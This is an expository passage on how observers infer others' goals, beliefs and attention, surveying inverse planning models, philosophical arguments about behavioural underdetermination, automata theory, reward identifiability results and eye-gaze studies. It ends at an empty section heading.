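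All this calculation is too slow if the observer wants to help while the other person is still busy. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained small language models to produce the hypotheses and their probabilities in one go. During training, a model was rewarded when its hypotheses made the observed actions probable, so nobody had to label the person's actual thoughts. In simulated household tasks, the best of these models helped a simulated person finish 19.1% faster. The speedup was 17.7% with Gemini-3-Flash and 9.4% with GPT-5.2, both without extended reasoning, which would have been too slow. In a simple grid world, the trained models gave speedups of up to 24.5%, while the two large models gave none because their guesses about the goal kept changing. With 12 human participants, the speedup was 19.7% with the small model and 23.4% with Gemini, a difference that could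 easily be due to chance.

The same experiments show why the prior matters. Almost any action looks probable if the model assumes that the person wants every object in the house. A prior that assigns such goals a lower probability prevents this. Without that prior, the time saved in the household tasks fell from 19.1% to 17.0%. Limiting the model to one hypothesis at a time had a larger effect, reducing the saving from 19.1% to 10.3%, because the model fixed on a hypothesis with too little evidence.

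The most direct check comes from Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. They simulated pedestrians and set their desires and beliefs, so they knew the right answers. Each pedestrian walked to one of 24 places, excluding any he believed were closed. An inverse-planning program, given the pedestrians' method of choosing routes and a record of where each had gone before, identified the right destination 34.8% of the time after half the walk, 67.7% after nine tenths and 93.1% at the end. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time, and a guess based only on past visits was right 12.3% of the time. The walk was therefore informative, but even a nearly ideal observer was usually wrong at the halfway point.

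False beliefs were much harder to infer. Doering and colleagues trained a separate neural network to identify which places a pedestrian thought were closed. It scored 33% on a measure that combines the share of false beliefs it found with the share of its findings that were correct. They trained it on the pedestrians' actual beliefs, which nobody could supply for real people.

### What the observer has to assume

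An inverse planner can only choose among the hypotheses on its list. The man in the office may be going to the coffee machine to talk to a colleague. If the chat is worth 5 to him, he passes the tap with probability 0.953, just as he would if he wanted coffee. If this explanation gets a prior of 0.2 and the others are scaled down to make room, the probability that he wants coffee falls from 0.74 to 0.53. An observer who never thought of the colleague can't tell from her posteriors that an explanation is missing, because they still add up to 1. She might suspect it if every explanation on her list made his behaviour improbable, but here two of them make it very probable.

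Using a language model to write the list of hypotheses makes it longer and more varied, but doesn't guarantee that it includes the correct one. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may suggest stereotyped hypotheses, which would then enter the calculation as serious candidates.

She also has to know what he could have seen or heard. Suppose a notice on the tap said it was out of order, and he must have read it. If he would take any drink, he now thinks the tap is broken, so that explanation gets the whole 0.55 that the observer had split between his thinking it broken and his thinking it worked. He would pass the tap whether he wanted coffee or any drink, so passing it is no longer evidence for either. The probability that he wants coffee stays at 0.45, whereas an observer who missed the notice would put it at 0.74.

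Gurney and Marsella think that this part of mindreading has had too little attention. In one of their examples, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If she has only read the label, she will think the bag contains chocolate. If a friend she trusts told her beforehand that it contains popcorn, she will probably believe the friend. To know what Sam believes, an observer has to know what information she received, in what order and from whom, and how much she trusted it.

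The observer's third assumption is β, and a wrong value can mislead her badly. Here are the posteriors for the man who passes the tap when only β changes:

| What the man has in mind | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants any drink | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Wants coffee | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Wants any drink but thinks the tap is broken | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Suppose he is absent-minded and his real β is 0.2. He may well have walked past the tap while thinking about something else, and there is a 34% chance that he would have been happy with water. An observer who takes him for a careful planner, with a β of 3, puts that chance at 0.2% and is nearly certain that he had a reason to walk on. If he is careful and she thinks he is absent-minded, she underuses the evidence and still gives a 34% chance to an explanation that his walk has almost ruled out.

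People seem to make some allowance for other people's mistakes. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, had people play a treasure hunt in which they could pay to watch another player who knew where things were hidden. They often watched for a step or two longer than was best under the researchers' model, perhaps in case the other player's last move had been a mistake.

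But β only covers random slips, not habits, which repeat the same mistake. Suppose the man would be just as happy with water but walks to the coffee machine every day out of habit. An observer who treats each walk as a fresh decision, with β at 1, multiplies the odds that he wants coffee in particular, rather than any drink, by 8 each time. After ten days she is wrongly convinced of this at odds of about a billion to one.

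Baker and colleagues suspect that people make this kind of mistake. They think that people may plan well when walking to get food, so assuming rationality gives true answers there. In other settings, such as the experiments psychologists use to show how badly people choose between gambles, observers may still expect people to plan well when they don't. Theory-theory predicts this error, since the observer applies a generalisation about rational people to cases where it doesn't hold.

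## The view that behaviour never settles what someone thinks

In the office example, an observer could not tell a man who wanted coffee from one who thought the tap was broken, but a second tap would have helped her. Sceptics about mindreading argue that some ambiguities would remain however many taps there were. In their view, even if she knew everything a man had ever done and everything he would do in any situation he might meet, she could still have two or more accounts of his mind and no evidence to choose between them.

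Philosophers argued for this view using imaginary people and machines. Mathematicians and computer scientists have since proved related results, which show more precisely what an observer can't learn from behaviour and what she would have to assume to learn more.

### Pain without behaviour, conversation without thought

Putnam, in *Brains and Behavior*, imagined a community of super-Spartans, who feel pain as much as anyone but have learned to suppress every involuntary sign of it. They don't jump up and down after stubbing a toe or jerk a hand back from a hot stove (*The Failure of Logical Behaviorism (Putnam)*, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi). A super-Spartan might still calmly mention that her hand hurts, so Putnam added people who never even talk about pain. Speaks (2006), in *Some objections to behaviorism*, calls them super-super-Spartans.

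If super-super-Spartans are even conceivable, behaviourism is false. But Putnam did not think their pain was unknowable. *Brains and behavior* (2002) explains that he wanted his story to be testable, so he imagined scientists discovering "V-waves" from human brains and learning to decode them, which would reveal the pain that the behaviour hid.

To trust such a decoder, though, the scientists would have to check it against people who do report pain, then assume that it also works on super-super-Spartans, whose training might have changed how their brains handle pain. The story is therefore a good argument that behaviour is not enough, but a weaker argument that a brain recording would be enough.

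Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, gives an example of the opposite kind, in which behaviour suggests a mind that isn't there. His machine holds typed conversations of limited length, say an hour. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in that time, so in principle programmers could list every sensible one in advance. When someone types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that line and sends back the next one. It answers each later line by finding a listed conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far. Its answers are as sensible as the programmers could make them, but it only looks them up. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it.

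*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. One obvious difference is that a machine with an hour's worth of entries has no replies left in the second hour. Block could make the list longer, but any finite list would eventually run out.

The list would also be impossibly large. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, a conversation of 100 words would have 10¹⁰⁰ versions, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't weaken Block's argument about what intelligence is, since he needs only a machine that is possible in principle. But a mindreader can rule out the complete list and conclude that anything able to talk sensibly for an hour is doing some other kind of processing, though she still has to find out which kind.

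The circularity that Malle discussed arises here too, because even a description of behaviour can take a mental state for granted. In a text for edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, Block points out that the same motions could be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause.

### Rival interpretations of everything a speaker says

An observer can learn what people think from what they say only by knowing what their words mean, and the philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that behaviour does not settle that either. He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing won't help her, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points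 at a part of one.

She could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one. But she would first have to translate the local word for "same". If she translates it as "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker talking about rabbit parts will give the answers she expects from one talking about rabbits. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say or would say, and still be incompatible with each other.

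Quine also thought that no further fact makes one of the translation manuals correct, so a linguist who knows how people are disposed to speak isn't missing a hidden fact about what they mean. An ordinary sceptic about the super-super-Spartans, by contrast, thinks there is a fact about their pain that their behaviour fails to reveal.

Donald Davidson extended the problem to beliefs. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and a man says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls are both two-masted boats, but they differ in where the rear mast stands. The man may have misjudged the position of the mast and formed a false belief about the boat, or he may have a true belief and use "yawl" to mean what other people call a ketch. His remark fits either explanation.

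Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is consistent and that most of his beliefs are true, then looks for meanings that fit those assumptions. If the man calls every ketch a yawl, even when he is standing on its deck, he probably uses the word differently, but if he does it only at a distance, he is probably mistaken about which boat he is seeing. Davidson thought charity was necessary for interpretation, because someone who was wrong about almost everything to do with boats would not have beliefs about boats at all.

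Charity rules out many absurd interpretations, but Davidson accepted that it leaves more than one. Suppose every object has exactly one shadow. One interpreter could take the name "Wilt" to refer to a man called Wilt and "is tall" to apply to tall things. Another could take "Wilt" to refer to Wilt's shadow and "is tall" to apply to the shadows of tall things. "Wilt is tall" is either true on both readings or false on both, and the speaker looks equally sensible either way. Davidson compared such schemes to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which use different numbers to record the same temperatures.

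That comparison works for shadows, which nobody is likely to confuse with a man in practice. It works less well for the yawl, because it matters to the crew whether their lookout has poor eyesight or an odd vocabulary. More observation will usually settle which it is, but only for an interpreter who already assumes the lookout is mostly right. Applying charity also requires knowing which sentences a speaker believes, so it gives bad results with a good liar.

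### Machines seen only from outside

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore gave the question a form that has exact answers. His machines have a finite number of internal states. Each state produces an output, and the current state and the input together determine the next state. As Calude, Calude and Khoussainov describe the task in *Deterministic Automata* (1996), an experimenter enters a sequence of inputs, watches the outputs, and tries to work out which state the machine started in.

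Here is a machine with four states and two inputs, a and b:

| State | Output | Next state after a | Next state after b |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | Y | N |
| Q | 0 | N | Y |
| N | 0 | N | N |
| Y | 1 | Y | Y |

The experimenter knows this table. She sees a 0, so the machine is in P, Q or N. For any two of these states, some test would separate them. Input a separates P from both Q and N, because only P leads to an output of 1. Input b separates Q from N in the same way.

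Yet she cannot always work out from a single run which of the three states the machine started in. If she enters a and sees a 1, it started in P. If she sees a 0, it started in Q or N, and she needs to try b to find out which. But entering a has left the machine in N in either case, and N never changes, so b can no longer distinguish the two. If she starts with b instead, she can fail to distinguish P from N for the same reason.

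If the three starting states are equally likely, a blind guess is right one time in three. The best single run raises this to two in three, because she is certain when she sees a 1 and otherwise has an even chance of guessing correctly. The run removes 0.92 of her initial 1.58 bits of uncertainty.

An experimenter could solve the problem with two copies of the machine in the same starting state, by entering a into one and b into the other. She can copy and restart a computer program, but she can't do this with a person. Suppose a man planning a surprise party wants to know whether the guest of honour has guessed. If he asks her, she will know about the party from then on, so he can't put a second question to her as she was before the first. People have an advantage over the machine because they remember. The guest can tell him that she had no idea until he asked, but he has to rely on her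 memory and honesty.

The present state is easier to find than the past one. After a single input, the experimenter knows that the machine is now in Y if she sees a 1, and in N if she sees a 0. Moore proved more generally that if all the states of a known machine differ in their behaviour, some sequence of inputs will reveal which state it ends in.

So far the experimenter has had a complete plan of the machine, which nobody has for a human being. Moore also considered an observer without a plan, and proved that no finite set of experiments can single out one machine from all possible machines, because a larger machine can always imitate the one she is studying for as long as she tests it. Suppose someone replaces N with a chain of 1,000 states that all output 0. Every input moves the machine one step along the chain, and the last state leads to Y. The new machine behaves just like the old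 one for 999 inputs, so an observer who stops there can't tell which one she has.

She can do better if she knows how many states the machine has and that it can always get from any state to any other. Moore showed that a long enough experiment will then identify the machine. Limits on what a mind could be like similarly let a mindreader dismiss the hypothesis that a friend of 30 years has been waiting for day 11,000 to turn on her.

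Some differences would never show up, however long an observer kept testing. Calude and colleagues describe two ten-state machines whose internal connections differ so much that neither can copy the other's workings step by step. Yet each state of one can be paired with a state of the other so that, starting from those states, the machines give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. Calude and colleagues also prove that behaviour determines the smallest machine that could produce it, apart from the names of its states. Merging all the states that no test could separate gives this machine. An ideal observer could discover it, but the real machine may have extra states that make no difference to anything it does.

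### The same conduct from opposite goals

A mindreader usually wants to know about goals, rather than about states in general as Moore's observer did. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an observer could work out a person's goals from her conduct without knowing how rational she is, even if he knew exactly what she would do in every situation.

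They divide an agent into goals, R, and a planner, p, which turns goals into conduct. The planner includes all her good sense and all her biases. The observer knows her conduct, π, and wants to find the pair for which

p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that any set of goals, R, is compatible with the observed behaviour. There is always at least one planner that turns R into exactly that behaviour, namely one that ignores R and behaves the same way whatever the goals are.

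One of the rival pairs is especially awkward. Take a chess player who beats everyone in his club. The natural explanation is that he wants to win and is good at finding the moves that serve his purpose. But he might want to lose and always choose the moves that serve his purpose worst. Write −p for a planner that treats any goals as p would treat their opposites. If it has the goals −R, the two minus signs cancel:

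(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

The two explanations therefore agree about every move he would ever make.

Choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits, as scientists often do, gives little reason to reject the second explanation, even though most people would dismiss it as perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that measure, the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one, because it adds little more than two minus signs.

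Simplicity may even favour explanations that are emptier than either. Suppose the shortest complete description of the chess player's conduct takes a million characters. No explanation can be much shorter, because running the explanation produces the conduct. But some explanations are hardly any longer:

| Planner | Goals |
|---|---|
| Does all this whatever the goals are | None |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what he does |
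| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To do anything except what he does |

Each of these empty explanations takes the million characters and adds a line or two. The true explanation would have to include how much he wants to win, how tiredness affects him, which traps he overlooks, and so on. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this needs a lot of information that the conduct alone doesn't supply. One of their reasons is that people disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, so any account of someone's biases involves many choices. They proved that the empty explanations are close to the simplest possible, but only conjecture that the true one is longer. The measure also depends on the programming language, and one could design a peculiar language in which the true explanation was the shortest.

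Evolution does not rule out the perverse chess player, because natural selection acts on what animals do and does not favour either of two animals that behave the same way. An anti-rational animal always works against its own goals, so one that wants to starve eats just as well as a rational animal that wants to live.

People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity is one, and so is the usual rule in inverse planning that agents are more likely to take better actions.

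Their poker example shows how much such assumptions contribute. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. She has a full house, and of the 990 hands Bob could hold, only the other two tens beat hers. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be in love with Bob, think from his manner that he has the tens, and want him to win a large pot. The two goals are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

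Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that one might tell the difference by looking at whether the procedure Alice follows estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. That would require knowing which parts of her brain stand for the cards and which for Bob. They also accept that, in practice, an observer could see what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but would interpret it using the same normative assumptions.

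### What further assumptions make recoverable

Later research has worked out how much of an agent's goals an observer can recover once she assumes something about the planner. A simple choice shows the principle. Suppose a woman picks red wine over white 88 times in 100, and that the odds of her choosing a wine depend on its utility in the way that inverse planning assumes. Then

β × (utility of red − utility of white) = log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2

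Her choices reveal only the product of β and the strength of her preference for red. If that product is 2, she may be moderately reliable, with a β of 1, and prefer red by 2 units, or very reliable, with a β of 4, and prefer red by half a unit. She may also have a β of −1, in which case she prefers white by 2 units but tends to pick the wine she likes less, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair. An observer who assumes that β is positive can learn which wine she prefers, and one who knows β can also learn by how much.

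Goals that take several steps are harder to recover. Haoyang Cao and colleagues studied them in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), assuming an agent of this kind with a known β. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and let γ be the weight it gives to the next step compared with this one. The rewards that fit its conduct are

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next situations)

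where v can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. Every choice of v gives a different set of rewards, and all of them explain the conduct perfectly.

Suppose a man turns left at a corner every morning and arrives at a park. He might value the park, or he might value turning left. While the streets stay the same, he would behave the same way in either case. If the council moves the park gate to the road on the right, a man who values the park will turn right. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to recover the rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them, if the environments differ in the right way and the rewards are the same in both. Watching one environment under two different values of the discount factor γ can also be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that, if the agent always acts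 optimally, the observer may need to see it in environments with every possible set of dynamics.

An observer may not need to remove all the ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2023) compares the ambiguity that different kinds of data leave with the ambiguity that different uses of the inferred rewards can tolerate. Two sets of rewards may lead to the same behaviour in one setting but different behaviour in another. Someone helping the man on his usual walk therefore doesn't need to know whether he likes the park or likes left turns, but someone designing a new street plan for him does.

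All these results depend on the assumed planner being roughly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that an observer with unlimited data can get β wrong and still rank the agent's options correctly, because a wrong β only stretches or shrinks the utilities she infers. But if she is wrong about how much the agent cares about the future, she can get the ranking wrong. For example, a man who skips his medicine may not value his health, or he may value it but give too little weight to the future.

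### Joining in

Butterfill (2012), in *Interacting mindreaders*, notes that the best-known philosophical theories of interpretation, including Davidson's, use only evidence available to someone watching from behind a one-way mirror. He argues that a mindreader who can interact with her target can sometimes know things that such an observer could not.

Butterfill starts with a weakness in purely observational mindreading, which he calls the problem of opaque means. To infer a goal from an action, an observer usually has to know what the action is good for. Someone who has never seen a baker's lame, a blade for scoring bread, may watch a baker use one without realising that the baker is trying to stop the loaf from cracking.

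Now suppose a father is struggling to get a twin pram onto a bus. A passing stranger takes hold of the front wheels, makes eye contact, raises her eyebrows and smiles. He can reason as follows:

1. She is about to act jointly with me.
2. I am not about to change my goal, which is to get the pram onto the bus.
3. So her goal will be to get the pram onto the bus.

Then she tips the pram in a way that makes no sense to him. He might conclude from the movement alone that she wants it out of her way. But because she has signalled that she is helping, he has reason to think she is tipping it as part of getting it on board. He has learned her goal without understanding her action or working out what she believes about his beliefs.

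Butterfill uses the same idea to explain how chimpanzees performed when they had to find food in one of two containers. They succeeded when they saw another chimpanzee reach for the right container and fail to get it, but not reliably when a human helpfully pointed to it. A chimpanzee that took the human to be joining in its search could have inferred that the pointing, like the reaching, was aimed at getting the food. In a related experiment, three-year-olds were better at finding a reward when an adult who held up a copy of the right container also had an engaging expression. This fits Butterfill's proposal, but the expression might also have helped the children understand that the adult was trying to tell them something.

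The father's inference depends on the stranger correctly understanding what he is trying to do and being willing to help. Butterfill accepts that it fails if she has misunderstood him or is trying to divert him. It would also fail with a thief who smiled, took the wheels and reached for the bag under the seat. Even when the inference succeeds, the father learns what she is trying to do but not why, so she may be kind or only impatient for the bus to leave.

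Interaction can reveal beliefs as well as goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can give a sufficiently capable agent goals, and see how it would pursue them, can extract a model of its surroundings from its choices. The proof uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose a robot has to pass through a door that sometimes sticks. An experimenter tells it to bet on whether the door will open more than 50 times in 100 attempts, then more than 60 times, and so on. A competent robot bets on the likelier result each time. If it changes its bet at about 70, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time.

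The theorem puts a limit on the error. Let P be the true probability that an action has a certain result, n the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ its maximum failure rate compared with a perfect agent. The estimate then differs from P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, with goals of 101 steps and a failure rate of 10%, this comes to about 7 percentage points. With goals of 1,001 steps, it falls to about 2. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have an accurate model of its surroundings, even if it often fails. But Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of agents that pursue only immediate results need not reveal anything about how the world works.

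They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The original proof covers only agents that see their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to randomness and to agents that see only part of their environment.

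The theorem recovers a model of how the world really works, because a capable agent must have learned this, but that model is not quite the same as the agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure would recover the agent's own model of the world, mistakes included, if we assumed instead that the agent acts consistently with that model. They make no claim about whether the agent uses the model to plan.

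The theorem does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann either. Inverse planning infers an agent's goals when the observer already knows how the agent pictures the world. Richens and colleagues instead start with known goals and infer the agent's picture of the world. The experimenter chose the robot's goals and checked that it usually achieved them, which rules out a robot that tries to fail. Nobody chooses a stranger's goals, so an observer has to infer her goals, beliefs and rationality from the same behaviour.

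### When the ambiguity matters

If two accounts of a person's mind predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, someone who wants only to predict her behaviour doesn't need to choose between them. For example, the members of a chess club can prepare for their next game against the champion without wondering whether he secretly wants to lose, if he would play the same moves either way.

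Actual observers see only a sample of a person's behaviour and infer the rest from their account of that person's mind. Different accounts may then give different predictions when something changes, as with the man at the corner when the park gate moves. Most everyday ambiguity is of this sort, and an observer can reduce it by varying the situation or asking a question. It is most harmful in situations unlike any the observer has seen, where she most needs the prediction.

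Even with a complete record of a person's behaviour, an observer could not tell what would happen if the person's way of thinking changed. Suppose a coach could make the chess champion better at pursuing his goals, whatever they are. The champion will win more often if he wants to win, but he will start to lose if he wants to lose and has been choosing his moves badly. Both explanations fit all his earlier games only because nobody had changed how he turns goals into moves.

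The ambiguity also matters to anyone who wants to help. A friend trying to help the champion has to know whether he wants weaker opponents or stronger ones. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that if a helper has no idea what a person's goals are, then for any plan the helper adopts, the person might have goals that make it at least half as bad as the worst mistake the helper could make. A surgeon operating on a super-super-Spartan could predict that she would lie still with or without an anaesthetic, but would still need to know whether she was in pain.

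## How much a person's gaze reveals

Even a complete record of someone's behaviour can leave her goals uncertain, but an observer often wants to know something much simpler. A man at a dinner table may only want to know whether the woman opposite is looking at the bottle or at the child beside it. Even if he can tell, her gaze reveals less about what she is attending to, still less about what she wants, and least about the task that has her looking round the table.

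### Where the eyes point

People can see very small eye movements. *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction?* (Hessels, 2020) reviews experiments in which observers judged where a live person was looking. From one or two metres away, they could detect the iris moving by less than a millimetre. When the person looked at objects placed between them, the observers' threshold was about 30 seconds of arc, or 1/120 of a degree. The smallest iris shift they can see seems to limit how well observers judge gaze.

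An observer who can detect an iris shift of 30 seconds of arc (1/120 of a degree) can't locate the object of the person's gaze that precisely. Seen from a metre away, the shift is about 0.15 mm. The eyeball has a radius of roughly 12 mm, so it must turn by about 0.7 degrees to move the iris that far. If the object is half a metre from the person's eyes, her line of sight then moves by about 6 mm, which is easily precise enough to tell whether she is looking at a bottle or a child.

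Observers judge gaze direction less accurately when the looker turns her head. In one early study that Hessels cites, their average error grew and their judgements became more scattered. In another, only the average error grew. The difference matters because an observer could learn to correct a constant error, such as a bias towards the direction of the head, but not scatter.

People also tend to think that others are looking at them. Edwards and Bayliss (2019), in *Seeing eye-to-eye*, showed volunteers photographs of faces for half a second each and asked whether the person was looking left, right or straight at them. In one experiment, 20 volunteers answered "straight at me" for 37.7% of the faces whose gaze was 5 degrees off and 9.6% of those 10 degrees off. The figures in a similar experiment were 34.6% and 5.8%. At one metre, a gaze 5 degrees off passes about 9 cm from the middle of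 the observer's face, close to the edge of the head.

In the first of these experiments, the volunteers recognised direct gaze 83% of the time. But only a fifth of the photographs showed it, so their "straight at me" answers were right about 47% of the time. This bias towards seeing direct gaze may be useful, since failing to notice that someone is looking at you can be harmful.

Past encounters with a face also affected how volunteers judged its gaze. In one experiment, some faces had always looked away from the place where the volunteers had to look next, while others had looked at it. In a later test, volunteers were slightly less likely to mistake averted gaze for direct gaze in the first group (18.8% of the time, compared with 21.6% in the second). The effect did not appear when the faces had moved their eyes only after the volunteers did. The effect and the sample were both small, but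 the result suggests that two observers with the same view of someone's eyes may disagree about where she is looking.

### Looking is not attending

People can shift their attention without moving their eyes, which psychologists call covert attention. A woman can keep watch on a child, for example, while looking at a bottle. An eye tracker records only where the eyes point, so researchers usually have to infer covert attention from how quickly people press a button when something appears in one place rather than another.

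People can take in information from places they aren't looking. When the syllable listeners hear doesn't match the one the speaker's lips form, they often perceive a third, an illusion known as the McGurk effect. Hessels reports that the illusion weakens considerably when listeners look 10 to 20 degrees away from the mouth, but becomes negligible only at 60 degrees. Someone looking past a speaker's shoulder may therefore still be using the speaker's lip movements. People can also recognise strong facial expressions from the corner of the eye.

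Covert attention has limits, because we see fine detail only with the centre of the retina. In one experiment, people learned faces better when they looked at the eyes, but not when they attended to the eyes without looking at them. In another, people watched a video of someone talking, and about 35% of their fixations (the pauses between eye movements) were on the mouth. This rose to about 55% as the researchers added louder voices and party music. Gaze is a better guide to attention when the person needs detail. The woman has to look at the bottle to read its label, though she can watch the child without looking at him.

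### What someone is about to ask for

People usually look at things before they ask for them, so gaze can reveal an intention before any words do. *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration* (Huang, Andrist and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 13 pairs of strangers making toy sandwiches. In each pair, the customer asked for 15 of the 23 ingredients on a table, one at a time and without pointing, and the worker put each one on the bread. They then swapped roles and made a second sandwich. Both wore eye-tracking glasses.

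The researchers recorded 334 requests and analysed the 276 for which they had enough gaze data. The chance of guessing correctly at random rose from 4.35%, with all 23 ingredients left, to 11.11%, with nine left. In 65.22% of the analysed requests, the customer asked for the ingredient she had glanced at last.

A program did better by using the history of the customer's glances. For each ingredient, its inputs were the number of times she had looked at it, the length of her first glance, her total looking time, and whether she had looked at it most recently. Total looking time was the most informative input. The program identified the right ingredient in 76.36% of cases, and its correct guesses came an average of 1.8 seconds before she spoke.

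That lead is less useful than it sounds. Huang and colleagues measured it from the program's last change of guess, which nobody could have known was the last until the customer spoke. When the program made that change, it gave the correct ingredient an average probability of only 0.36, which rose to 0.75 by the time she spoke. A worker who wanted to be fairly sure before reaching for the ham would have had to wait. Another version of the program guessed only when it gave an ingredient a probability above 0.5. It guessed in 71% of cases and was right in 86% of those.

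The researchers examined 62 wrong guesses. In 23 of them, the tracker had recorded no glance at the ingredient the customer then requested. She may have chosen it during an earlier round, or the tracker may have missed the glance. In other cases, the customer had divided her gaze between two or more ingredients, or had looked longer at one she didn't choose, perhaps because she changed her mind. Some of these errors may not be failures of mindreading, because a customer who is still choosing has no settled intention to read.

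Huang and colleagues measured how much information a customer's glances encode, using equipment accurate to half a degree. They did not test how well people could read the same glances. A human worker might miss some of them but could also use other evidence, such as the customer's expression or what she has already ordered. If she has just asked for peanut butter, she may well want jelly.

### The dispute over Yarbus

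In a famous study published in 1967, the Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus recorded one person's eye movements over Ilya Repin's painting *Unexpected Visitor*, which shows a man walking in on a family that did not expect him. Yarbus gave the viewer different instructions, such as estimating the family's wealth or remembering their clothes, and the eyes followed a strikingly different path each time. Many readers concluded that an observer could infer the task from the path.

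Yarbus's experiment doesn't directly show that an observer can infer a viewer's task from their eye movements. *Advanced statistical methods for eye movement analysis and modeling* (2015) explains that the experiment concerned the likelihood, which is the probability of the eye movements given the task, while an observer needs the posterior, which is the probability of the task given the eye movements. Even if two tasks produce different eye movements on average, those movements can overlap so much that a single recording gives little evidence of which task the viewer was doing.

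Greene, Liu and Wolfe (2012), in *Reconsidering Yarbus*, tested whether eye movements reveal a viewer's task. They asked people to look at photographs for ten seconds each while memorising the picture, working out which decade it came from, judging how well the people in it knew each other, or estimating their wealth. From the eye movements, a program could identify the photograph and the viewer more often than chance, but it identified the task only 25.9% of the time, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing. Giving viewers a minute per photograph made little difference, and human judges who saw the eye paths drawn over the photographs also failed to identify the task.

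Other researchers then analysed the same recordings. Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, identified the task more often than chance, and so did Kanan and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis*. Haji-Abolhassani and Clark did much better in the same year. Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data*, list the methods and most of the results:

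| Researchers | Classifier | Accuracy (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greene and colleagues | Linear discriminant, correlation and support vector machine | 25.9% |
| Borji and Itti | Boosting, which combines many weak rules | 34.1% |
| Kanan and colleagues | Multi-fixation pattern analysis | 37.9% |
| Haji-Abolhassani and Clark | Hidden Markov models of where fixations cluster | 59.6% |

Since the recordings were the same, the differences in results must come from how they were analyzed. Greene and colleagues had relied mainly on summaries such as the number of fixations and their average length, which leave out the order in which the eyes visited things. Their failure to identify the task showed a limit of their methods and didn't show that the eye movements held no information about it.

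Borji and Itti also repeated Yarbus's experiment with 21 people, 15 scenes and his seven questions. They identified the question 24.21% of the time, against a chance level of 14.29%. Yarbus's idea therefore still stands, but an accuracy of 34% with four tasks gives only about 0.03 of the two bits needed to identify the task, assuming the errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. An accuracy of 59.6% gives only about 0.4 bits. On the same assumption, the sandwich program's guesses gave between 1.7 and 2.7 bits about the next ingredient, depending on how many were left.

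Some researchers have reported much higher accuracies with other tasks. Coco and Keller reached 84%, against a chance level of 33%, using tasks in which people searched a picture, described it or named objects in it. Those tasks make quite different demands, since two involve speaking. When Cole and colleagues applied the same method to their own recordings, it did no better than chance. They also warn against experiments that include reading, because lines of print make the eyes move in rows. A program can then detect that someone is looking at text without detecting anything about her state of mind.

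Cole and colleagues had students search pictures for a small letter, memorise them or rate how pleasant they were. A neural network given raw eye positions and pupil size identified the task 52.6% of the time in one group of students and 53.7% in another; chance was 33%. Its accuracy fell to 43.6% and 44.9% when the researchers first turned each recording into a picture, in which later points covered earlier ones. Memorising was the hardest task to identify.

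### Human judges

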